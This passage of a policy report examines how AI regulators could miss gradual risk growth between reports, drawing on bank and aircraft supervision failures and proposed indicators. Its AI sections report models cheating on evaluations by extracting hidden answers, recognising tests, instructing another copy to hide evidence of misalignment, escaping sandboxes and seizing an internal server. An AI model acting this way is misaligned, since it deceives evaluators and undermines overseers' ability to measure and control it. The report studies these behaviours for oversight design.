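Their paper analyses legal texts, so it shows how a change could escape notice, not that one has. Work on Anthropic gives a better idea of how much outsiders may be missing. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.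 He argues that someone looking only at public models could make a case for a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If he is right, an official who tracked every public release could have concluded that nothing much had changed.

### A baseline that moves

A rule that compares each period with the one before can miss steady growth, as the earlier monthly example showed. Quarterly reporting can have the same problem, and more frequent reports can make it worse.

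Suppose that Larch sends a short summary every quarter, and must send a full report if the number of commands its agents run without human approval has risen by 20% since the last summary. That number rises by 15% a quarter.

| Quarter | Level | Rise since last summary | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 32% |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 75% |
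| 8 | 306 | 15% | 206% |

Larch never has to file a full report, although its agents run about three times as many unapproved commands after two years (1.15^8 ≈ 3.06). If the rule used the starting level as a fixed baseline, Larch would have to file one in the second quarter. With the moving baseline, an indicator could rise by just under 20% every quarter and end up almost 4.3 times as high over the same two years without triggering a full report.

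If Larch sent summaries twice a year, each would show a rise of 32% and trigger a full report. If an oversight body asked for quarterly summaries instead, hoping to notice changes sooner, it would get no full reports unless it also changed the baseline.

With a fixed baseline, an indicator that passes the threshold will probably stay above it, so every later summary triggers a full report and officials may stop paying attention. They could instead reset the baseline only after reading a full report and accepting the new level. If Larch's indicator kept rising 15% a quarter, Larch would then have to file four full reports in two years, and officials would have to decide each time whether the higher level was acceptable.

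None of the four legal regimes defines "material" with a number such as 20%, but it is natural to judge a new model against the last one. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating outside human control. It found no critical changes in the new model's tools, architecture or training incentives and called it a "low-risk incremental improvement". Over a series of models, each such judgement could be correct even if the changes added up to a large one. METR guarded against this by also estimating the length of task the model could complete half the time. Its estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which anyone can compare with the figure for a much older model.

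### How much changes between reports

A report also becomes less accurate while officials wait for the next one. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months. A quantity that grows this fast is 2^(*m*/4) times as large after *m* months, or about 1.7 times after a quarter, 2.8 times after half a year and 8 times after a year. By the time a six-monthly update is due, the figure in the previous one is therefore about 65% too low. If Larch also takes six weeks to prepare its report, the quantity will grow by another 30% before anyone at the oversight body reads it.

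The length of task a model can complete in a test does not measure risk, and may not measure useful work well either. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He found that from June to October 2026, the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. If that continues, reports about actual work will go out of date more slowly than one would expect from the four-month figure.

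But other internal quantities have changed very quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at customer prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use more than doubled in that month to $23,000. An official relying on quarterly summaries would have learned of this rise in January at the earliest, because October falls in the quarter that ends in December. Agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose more slowly, from 23% in March to 46% in October.

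The figures show that a developer's reliance on its models can change a great deal between two reports, though higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Researchers may have switched to a more expensive model, and agents that analyse results in a sealed environment are less dangerous than agents that can change the company's code.

### Does a duty over the model's whole life solve this?

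A defender of the EU's rules could point out that the Code of Practice expects developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. Kwon and Casper agree that this deals with continuous change more directly than a fixed schedule does.

Kwon and Casper also give a reason to think the duty covers many internal models. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, a model should count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent usually needs tools and connections, so they think most internal models in regular use would qualify. This gives the Commission a better argument than the disputed exception for real-world testing, but no court has confirmed it. Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly a high-level safety framework for an internal-only model, because detailed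 model reports are due when a model goes on the market. But if the recital applies, Larch might owe a model report too, and their paper doesn't resolve this question.

Suppose Larch writes in its first report that the risk is acceptable as long as its agents cause fewer than two harmful events per million tasks. If the current rate of one rises by 15% a quarter, it will pass two in the fifth quarter, and Larch will have to update its explanation even though no single quarter looked alarming. The EU rule works better here than the 20% rule did because the limit stays fixed.

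But Larch updates its report every six months and can revise the limit each time. If each update sets the limit at twice the current rate, the limit will rise from 2.0 to 2.6, 3.5 and then 4.6 over eighteen months, and the actual rate will never reach it. The AI Office receives each version with a log of changes. An official who compared the four versions would see the limit rising, but each update would look reasonable by itself, so the official might not think to compare them.

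Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market, and that developers can generally meet their duty to update through periodic reports that may not help regulators monitor agents. The first claim seems too strong for the most capable models, given the six-monthly updates and incident reports. The second is harder to answer, because the whole-life duty makes Larch responsible for noticing a gradual change but gives the AI Office much less help in noticing one itself.

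### Tests that reach their ceiling

Better measurements would help with all of these problems, but some of the best tests have stopped distinguishing between strong models. To estimate a model's ability, testers need some tasks that it can do and some that it can't. METR's suite had far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Suppose one model can handle 20-hour tasks and another 80-hour tasks. Both will solve nearly everything in such a suite, so their scores will be similar.

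Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this ceiling in February 2026. METR's 12-hour estimate for it was more than double the figure for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because METR had to guess how long many of the longest tasks would take a person. She still concluded that her January forecasts for the whole year had been too conservative. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argued more cautiously that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. An oversight body would have had the same difficulty, and its decision might have depended on whether it believed Cotra or Lee.

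Cheating made the next measurements even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended on how METR scored such attempts:

- 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours
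- 71 hours if METR discarded them, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same runs. METR considered none of them robust. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was probably a sensible judgement about one model. But an oversight body that wants to know whether progress has departed from the long-term trend can't use that trend as evidence.

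METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Harder tasks let testers measure more capable models, at least for a while, but a score from November can then be compared with one from June only if testers also run the older model on the new tasks. Even after the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

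### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 4% of ordinary tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 3%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises three quarters of the tests, they will measure 1%. The measured rate will have fallen by two thirds, although the risk in ordinary use hasn't changed.

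Some evidence suggests that this could happen with real models. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and found it substantially aware of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. This evidence doesn't prove that Sol behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems.

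METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The fall in sandbox escapes between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 could have the same explanation. METR believes testing before release can't settle whether a model has improved or is evading detection, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

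### Models that keep learning

Even an accurate test describes only the model that evaluators tested. Today's public models mostly stay fixed between updates. They may remember a user's name by storing it as text, but conversations don't alter their weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary coding assistant to consider what would happen if conversations did alter the weights.

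Suppose an AI assistant passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and they usually have a legitimate reason for asking, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. Nobody has attacked it or decided to weaken its safeguards, but after six months the original test results no longer reflect how it behaves. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the assistant could also learn from the tests how to pass them.

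One proposed remedy is to require a new evaluation once a model differs by more than a set amount from the version that evaluators tested. Comparing against that fixed baseline would catch small changes that add up over time, which a comparison with last week's model would miss. Researchers would first need a reliable way to measure how much a model has changed.

The essay says that continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale by January 2026 and probably would not soon. But developers can already do a milder version internally by fine-tuning a model as often as they like. If Larch retrained its internal agent every week, it would produce about 13 versions between quarterly summaries.

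### Too few people to compare the reports

In late 2025 the EU AI Office was about 15 people short of its goal of 140, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. METR, which studies a much narrower set of risks, employs about 30.

Low pay makes the shortage harder to fix. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. Senior experts in AI companies' European offices can expect $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares. The UK institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while it is unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power for large evaluations.

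An understaffed office would probably miss gradual change first, although these figures don't prove that this office has missed anything. Officials have to respond to an incident report within days, but nobody outside the office will notice if they put off comparing Larch's last four model reports.

### Growing used to small departures

People inside an organisation can see a change and still not treat it as a warning, even if nobody is reckless or dishonest. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

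A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an activity has a 2% chance of disaster each time, 25 attempts still have a 60% chance of passing without one.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same process threatens AI companies. It identifies four mechanisms: pressure to launch, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and oversight that loses its independence. It illustrates the third with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had worked around small faults informally instead of systematically reporting or analysing them. It also cites a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, health care and rail industries.

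OpenAI's decision to continue testing despite the early signs before the Hugging Face attack could be an example of a gradual shift. But the record would look much the same if engineers in a hurry had misread an unfamiliar signal.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated revisions of safety frameworks fit their theory, but also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety evidence, which would indicate learning, or competitors' moves, which would indicate normalisation of risk. Nobody seems to have done this yet. The historical cases can't show how common normalisation of risk is, because Barkett and colleagues chose well-investigated disasters. They also point out that AI companies talk about such risks far more openly than NASA or the nuclear industry did at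 a similar stage, although awareness may not be enough.

Normalisation of deviance therefore remains an inference for AI, and applying it to supervisors is a further inference. This seems plausible, because officials who read eight summaries from Larch, each slightly worse than the last and none followed by an accident, could get used to the trend just as Larch's engineers did.

### Categories that no longer fit

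Officials may also miss a change because their categories hide it. Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, made this argument in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators treated very different investments as equally safe because they all had AAA ratings. He warns that banks could make a similar mistake by treating AI as just another kind of software, statistical model or outside service. His evidence comes from finance and his advice concerns banks that use AI, so his argument applies to frontier developers only by analogy.

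Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI under the AI Act and couldn't reach a firm answer for almost 40%. The study was done before the Act was final, and it covered finished products, not frontier models. Categories could easily cause a similar problem with internal agents. Larch might list its agent as an "internal research tool" in January, when it could only read code, and again in June, when it could start training runs. The entry would be accurate both times, and an official who counted the tools in each category would find no change.

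### Deference to the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. It would make gradual change especially easy to miss, because a deferential official tends to accept the developer's view that each step is minor.

Developers have influence over the EU's rules. Industry representatives make up most of the committee that writes technical standards under the AI Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The Act also gave model developers a leading role in drafting the Code of Practice, and critics complained that several American companies had privileged access near the end. The final text often lets developers choose the measures they consider "appropriate". Some of this is hard to avoid, because few people outside the companies know enough to write detailed rules. Barkett and colleagues argue that the gap in expertise widens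 each year, because people gain that expertise mainly by building frontier models.

Independent evaluators can depend on developers too. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

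None of this shows that officials have ignored a change they could see. The Commission's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence against outright regulatory capture. A stronger test would be whether the Commission ever rejects a developer's claim that a change was immaterial.

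## How did supervisors of banks and aircraft miss gradual change?

Banking and aviation regulators have much stronger powers than most of the bodies that watch AI developers, but they have also missed gradual changes. Official inquiries examined how this happened with Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in 2023; Northern Rock, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2007; and the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes within five months.

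In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Tarullo distinguishes two problems at SVB: supervisors didn't appreciate how severe some risks were, and they didn't follow through on problems they had identified. The distinction also applies to the other cases. Supervisors fail to see a change when they never get the evidence or don't understand what it means, and they fail to act when they understand enough to justify a response but delay or don't insist. More frequent reports help only with failures to see.

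### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) customers were mostly technology and life-science companies. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review describes how the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these companies deposited their money. SVB put most of it into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. That year its customers began to withdraw more than they deposited. At SVB, 94% of deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so customers with uninsured deposits had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

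The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was SVB's main federal supervisor and already had most of the relevant data.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | SVB managed its interest-rate risk poorly | Gave advice, but issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | SVB's liquidity planning had basic weaknesses | Issued six findings; put off a downgrade |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were all weak | Issued three findings; downgraded the bank in August |
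| July 2022 | SVB had failed its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals | Accepted that the shortfall was "operational" |
| November 2022 | SVB's interest-rate models were unreliable | Issued one finding; planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | SVB was an example of a large bank with significant risks | Briefed the Federal Reserve's Board |

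Supervisors were slow to act partly because of how the Federal Reserve sorts banks by size. In July 2018 it raised the threshold for its stricter large-bank group from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which kept Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) out of the group for at least three more years. From 2017 to 2020, scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40% even though the bank was growing quickly. Supervisors told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they hadn't increased their work as SVB approached $100 billion, partly because senior officials worried about imposing large-bank standards too early.

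SVB moved to the stricter group in February 2021, but the Federal Reserve had no plan for the move and had to build a new team afterwards. In autumn 2021 that team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but decided with colleagues that it didn't yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The first downgrade came in August 2022, 18 months after the move. Supervisors then began drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its problems, but the bank failed before they finished it.

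Before 2021, the supervisors mostly failed to see the danger. One common indicator made SVB look safe because it counted large uninsured deposits as a stable source of money. From late 2021, the main problem was that supervisors failed to act. By failing the withdrawal test in July 2022, SVB broke a federal rule, and supervisors should have ordered it to correct the problem immediately. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wrote in his cover letter to its review (Federal Reserve, 2023) that supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough.

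Supervisors seem to have failed mainly by not acting, but they also hadn't fully understood the danger when the bank collapsed. Tarullo finds that they concentrated on SVB's process for managing withdrawals and looked too little at how exposed it actually was. The Federal Reserve OIG, the central bank's internal watchdog, also concluded in its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that examiners should have looked more closely at rising interest rates. Staff elsewhere in the Federal Reserve did look more closely, and its *Additional Topics* chapter describes presentations in September and October 2022 on banks' unrealised losses. The reviewers couldn't tell whether this kind of work had changed how anyone supervised SVB.

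The review proposed better ways to identify risks, stronger banks, more assertive supervisors and clearer procedures. The banking agencies changed some practices, but Tarullo thinks small reforms will help only a little. He also cites a report from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

### Did the rules or the supervisors fail SVB?

The Federal Reserve calculated that under the rules in force before 2019, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The bank would have had to address these shortfalls. It would also have had to report $1.9 billion less capital, because the old rules counted unrealised losses on some of its securities.

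The effect on capital was fairly small. Tarullo cites an estimate that SVB's equity at the end of 2022 was $15 billion as reported, but would have been minus $3 billion with its securities valued at market prices. Under the old capital rule, SVB would have reported only about a tenth of that $18 billion difference. The liquidity rule looks more important, because a 17% shortfall would have been hard to dismiss as operational.

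Tarullo says almost everyone blamed supervision for SVB's failure, including banks' trade associations and members of Congress who disagree about most banking rules. He is a little suspicious of this consensus because Congress never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, which lets critics blame supervision for almost any bank failure. But he considers SVB's supervision woefully inadequate. In his view, supervisors' job is to notice when a bank follows the rules but is less safe than the rules were meant to make it, and SVB reported capital well above the minimum.

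The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* rejects the Federal Reserve's criticism of the 2018 deregulation and points instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. These explain why the bank failed when it did, but not why supervisors underestimated the risk at such an unusually exposed bank.

The reviewers also blamed a change in culture that made supervisors gather more evidence before acting. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, considers this one of the review's most interesting but also vaguest conclusions. No written policy required the change, and the evidence comes largely from interviews with staff, who had some reason to blame their superiors. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff wrote the review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks.

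Weak rules probably mattered most before 2021, because the higher threshold kept SVB out of the stricter group while it grew. They are a poor excuse for what happened after July 2022, when supervisors already had a clear violation to act on.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock grew over about a decade into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It funded this growth largely with short-term borrowing from other banks instead of customers' deposits, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. When banks stopped lending to each other in August 2007, Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for help. Depositors then rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

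Its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), could have noticed this dependence, because the bank had built it up publicly over years. A column in the trade paper Money Marketing, reposted by the campaign group EMAG, said that Money Marketing should arguably have seen the trouble coming too. FSA staff had also met the bank's managers, but the FSA panel that decided in February 2006 how closely to supervise the bank received only the staff's conclusions, without a record of what had been said.

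The panel chose the lightest level of supervision and extended the period between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). From then until the crisis, the FSA held only one set of regular supervisory meetings with the bank, five meetings in April 2007. Its internal auditors found a typed record of just one. Pollock (2008) reported in *FSA's many failings* that even the auditors couldn't quite establish what had happened.

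The extra year between reviews made little difference, because even on the two-year schedule the next review would have been due in February 2008, the month Northern Rock was nationalised. The FSA needed to notice between reviews that the bank had become riskier, and then bring the next review forward. It was unlikely to do that with one set of meetings in 18 months.

The FSA admitted it hadn't supervised Northern Rock intensively or rigorously enough to challenge the board on the risks of its business model. A parliamentary committee had already criticised the FSA for spending too little time and too few resources on the bank, as Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock* reported. The weakness probably extended beyond one team, since the FSA later acknowledged flaws in its approach to supervising banks in general in a statement about the Royal Bank of Scotland.

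The FSA's main failure at Northern Rock was not seeing the change, partly because it had decided that the bank needed little attention. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). Varma objects in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* that anyone can criticise supervisors with hindsight. That is a reasonable reply to claims that the FSA should have predicted the credit crisis, but a weaker defence of the missing records, because a supervisor needs records whether or not a crisis follows.

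Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision* lists the reforms the auditors recommended, including more contact between senior officials and important firms, more attention to liquidity and stress tests, better use of information, and more resources for supervision. Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work between two new regulators.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

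The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a new version of that aircraft. The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, so Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling similar, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

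The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive" during development. Boeing had designed it for sharp turns at high speed, then modified it to work at low speed as well. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single faulty sensor.

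The FAA had many documents about the aircraft, but they didn't describe MCAS accurately. Boeing and the FAA hadn't updated parts of the safety assessment as the software changed, and no document the FAA received evaluated MCAS as a complete function. MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs wasn't fully aware of it.

The FAA had delegated many approvals to Boeing employees. The experts found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though they didn't object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. The FAA's oversight office may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with important parts of the project. The experts also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees making decisions for the FAA.

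The certification rules made gradual change easier to miss. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it has to reassess only the parts it changes and the areas they affect. The experts concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process and that it worked well for separate changes. But the process didn't adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes or the way systems interact.

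It is clearer in this case than at either bank that the regulator's main failure was not seeing the problem, at least until the first crash. After that crash, the FAA issued emergency instructions for pilots but left the aircraft in service. The second crash came 132 days after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The experts didn't examine in depth whether it should have acted sooner, although they recommended that the FAA review how it assesses risk after a fatal accident.

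They also recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, involving the FAA earlier, and reviewing the agency's staffing. The FAA appointed independent specialists to evaluate the redesigned software. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

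These cases can't show how often supervisors miss gradual change, because the inquiries took place only after things had gone wrong. Tarullo points out that the public rarely learns about supervisors' successes. Studies of larger samples of banks suggest that supervision has, on the whole, made banking safer.

Banking and aviation differ most from AI in how well regulators can measure risk. Banks have audited accounts and calculate their capital and liquidity in standard ways, so the Federal Reserve could work out how far SVB would have fallen short of rules that no longer applied to it. Aircraft have certified designs, so a regulator can compare a modified aircraft with an approved one. AI developers have no audited accounts of their models' risks and no certified designs. If Larch's safeguards were inadequate, nobody could put a figure such as 17% on the shortfall. For now, the banking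 case for stricter numerical limits therefore applies poorly to AI.

Tarullo explains that regulators can't observe a bank's risk of failure directly, as they can a factory's pollution, so they rely on substitutes such as capital. Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of capital by the official measure while market prices implied that it was insolvent. Similarly, the regulator certified the 737 MAX's design without properly understanding it. If AI developers and officials eventually agree on common risk measures, those measures could also falsely reassure them.

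Regulators are more likely to miss changes in AI than in banking because AI lacks common measures and they have less access to information. SVB's supervisors could read its internal reports and question its managers, while most bodies that monitor AI developers have to rely on what companies choose or are required to share. Boeing is a closer comparison than SVB, because the FAA depended on Boeing for information about a system that Boeing kept changing.

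The most useful lesson from the MAX is about systems that gain authority in small steps. An assessment of Larch's agent from when it could only read code is of little use now that the agent starts training runs. A supervisor could require a new assessment of the whole system whenever it gains the power to do something important without human approval. The supervisor would need only an accurate list of permissions and the date of the last full assessment, not an agreed measure of risk. Someone would still have to decide which powers are important.

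SVB's supervisors took 18 months to issue a downgrade after the bank joined the stricter group. AI supervisors may not have that long. An indicator that doubles every four months, as task lengths did in METR's tests, becomes about 23 times as large in 18 months (2^4.5). Even one that rises by 15% a quarter would more than double in that time. Supervisors should therefore start studying a developer before it crosses a legal threshold, and a new team should be free to contradict an old judgement without waiting.

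Supervisors can also watch for companies that change their assumptions when a result is inconvenient. In April 2022, SVB was in breach of its own limit on interest-rate risk. It changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, without reducing the risk. Tarullo writes that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine." The rising limit in Larch's safety explanations would be the same kind of warning, even to an official who didn't know what the limit should be.

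Failures to act are harder to prevent. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had received six serious liquidity findings in November 2021. If the Federal Reserve had required a downgrade whenever such findings stayed open for a year, it would have had to downgrade SVB four months before the collapse. A similar deadline could work for AI, but it might encourage companies to make superficial repairs, and some problems take more than a year to fix. It would also have little force if the British and American testing institutes imposed it.

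## Which indicators would show risk changing between reports?

AI still lacks common measures of risk like those bank supervisors use. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concluded in January 2026 that nearly all the evidence on how far AI was automating AI research came from companies' voluntary, irregular disclosures.

Several proposals from 2026 would make such information available regularly. Ideally, an indicator would change before anyone gets hurt, developers could improve it only by reducing the risk, and disclosing it wouldn't reveal trade secrets. None of the proposals meets all three criteria, but some make up for weaknesses in others.

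### Questions about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer a standard list of questions about the models they use for privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the training systems. The questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to the public ones, where they are ahead, how they score on a few benchmarks of AI research, and what share of the company's internal inference they use
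- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they run without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews
- **Safeguards:** which controls are in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment
- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, how the company responds to worrying behaviour, and how often it reviews its rules.

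Inference means running a trained model to get an output. Developers would report privileged models' share of internal inference as an average over the month before publication. If they published every 90 days, the average would leave out about 60 days of each period, and a developer could run its agents hardest on those days. A share also doesn't show growth in total use. If Larch's privileged models use 60 of 100 units of internal inference in March and 180 of 300 in June, the share is 60% both times, although their use has tripled. Charnock and colleagues would let developers report normalised figures to protect their plans. An index of use with the first quarter set to 100 would protect those plans and still show the tripling.

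Longer unsupervised runs should be an early sign of rising risk, because someone has to leave an agent alone for longer before it can do more damage unattended. But the suggested answers are only "seconds", "minutes", "hours" or "days", so Larch could go from two-hour runs to twenty-hour runs without changing its answer. It could also have an employee click "continue" every hour to keep its reported runs short. A developer might prefer not to disclose long runs, since they could attract criticism or a regulator's attention.

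The share of training-pipeline changes that humans review can also stay the same while the number of unreviewed changes grows. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Reviewers who check 95% of changes miss 50 out of 1,000, but 400 out of 8,000. A company could also count a ten-second glance as a review, which is one reason to ask how it reviews changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest also reporting the number of defects found, probably in private reports, because the figures could expose gaps in a company's oversight.

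Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. Under the EU rules, Larch's permission to start training runs could go unreported for 149 days. The 90-day limit would shorten that wait even if Larch decided the change was insignificant. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate periodic reports to a section in the documents that accompany new models, because work unconnected to a release might otherwise go unreported.

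To limit the burden on companies, they prioritise four questions: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, where internal models are ahead of public ones, which safeguards are in place, and how much of the training pipeline humans review. These questions are useful for assessing a company's precautions but less useful for detecting gradual change, because only the one about human review requires a numerical answer.

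### Measuring how far AI does AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Many concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code than people can check. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept.

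Five metrics come from experiments. Three of them measure how well AI does research tasks, how AI alone compares with people and mixed teams, and how much less computing power a given result needs each year. The other two measure misaligned behaviour and how often a company's monitors catch a model that testers have told to sabotage research. Two more metrics come from staff surveys, one about productivity and one about AI's role in high-stakes decisions such as whether to start a training run.

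Companies would take the other seven from their own records:

- how researchers spend their time
- how many defects AI-made work contains, sorted by how closely people checked it
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for example by hiding misbehaviour
- the number of researchers and the spread of their performance
- how the company divides its computing power between activities
- computing costs as a share of all spending on AI research
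- which actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none.

The permission list would have helped most in Larch's case. It records a decision, so it changes the day engineers stop approving training runs, before any accident. It also requires fairly few resources, and Chan and colleagues include it among the most feasible ways for companies to start tracking oversight. Larch could still hide the change by writing that its agents may "manage experiments". A permission list also leaves out any access that agents obtain for themselves, as OpenAI's did when they took control of an internal server. Officials would therefore also need the count of subversion attempts, although that count depends on how hard the company looks for them.

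Financial measures are harder to disguise but slower to show change. If computing rises from 70% to 80% of research spending, AI may be replacing researchers, or chips may have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues accept that no metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend reading several together. For example, they would worry if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising.

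A single measure, such as a staff survey, can be misleading. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence estimate that the model had the same effect as speeding up staff by only about 1.55 times. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey on model use was little evidence of the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detail, and had found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately. Repeating a biased survey could still reveal a change if the bias stayed the same, but staff who know that a high answer might bring new restrictions have a reason to answer lower next time.

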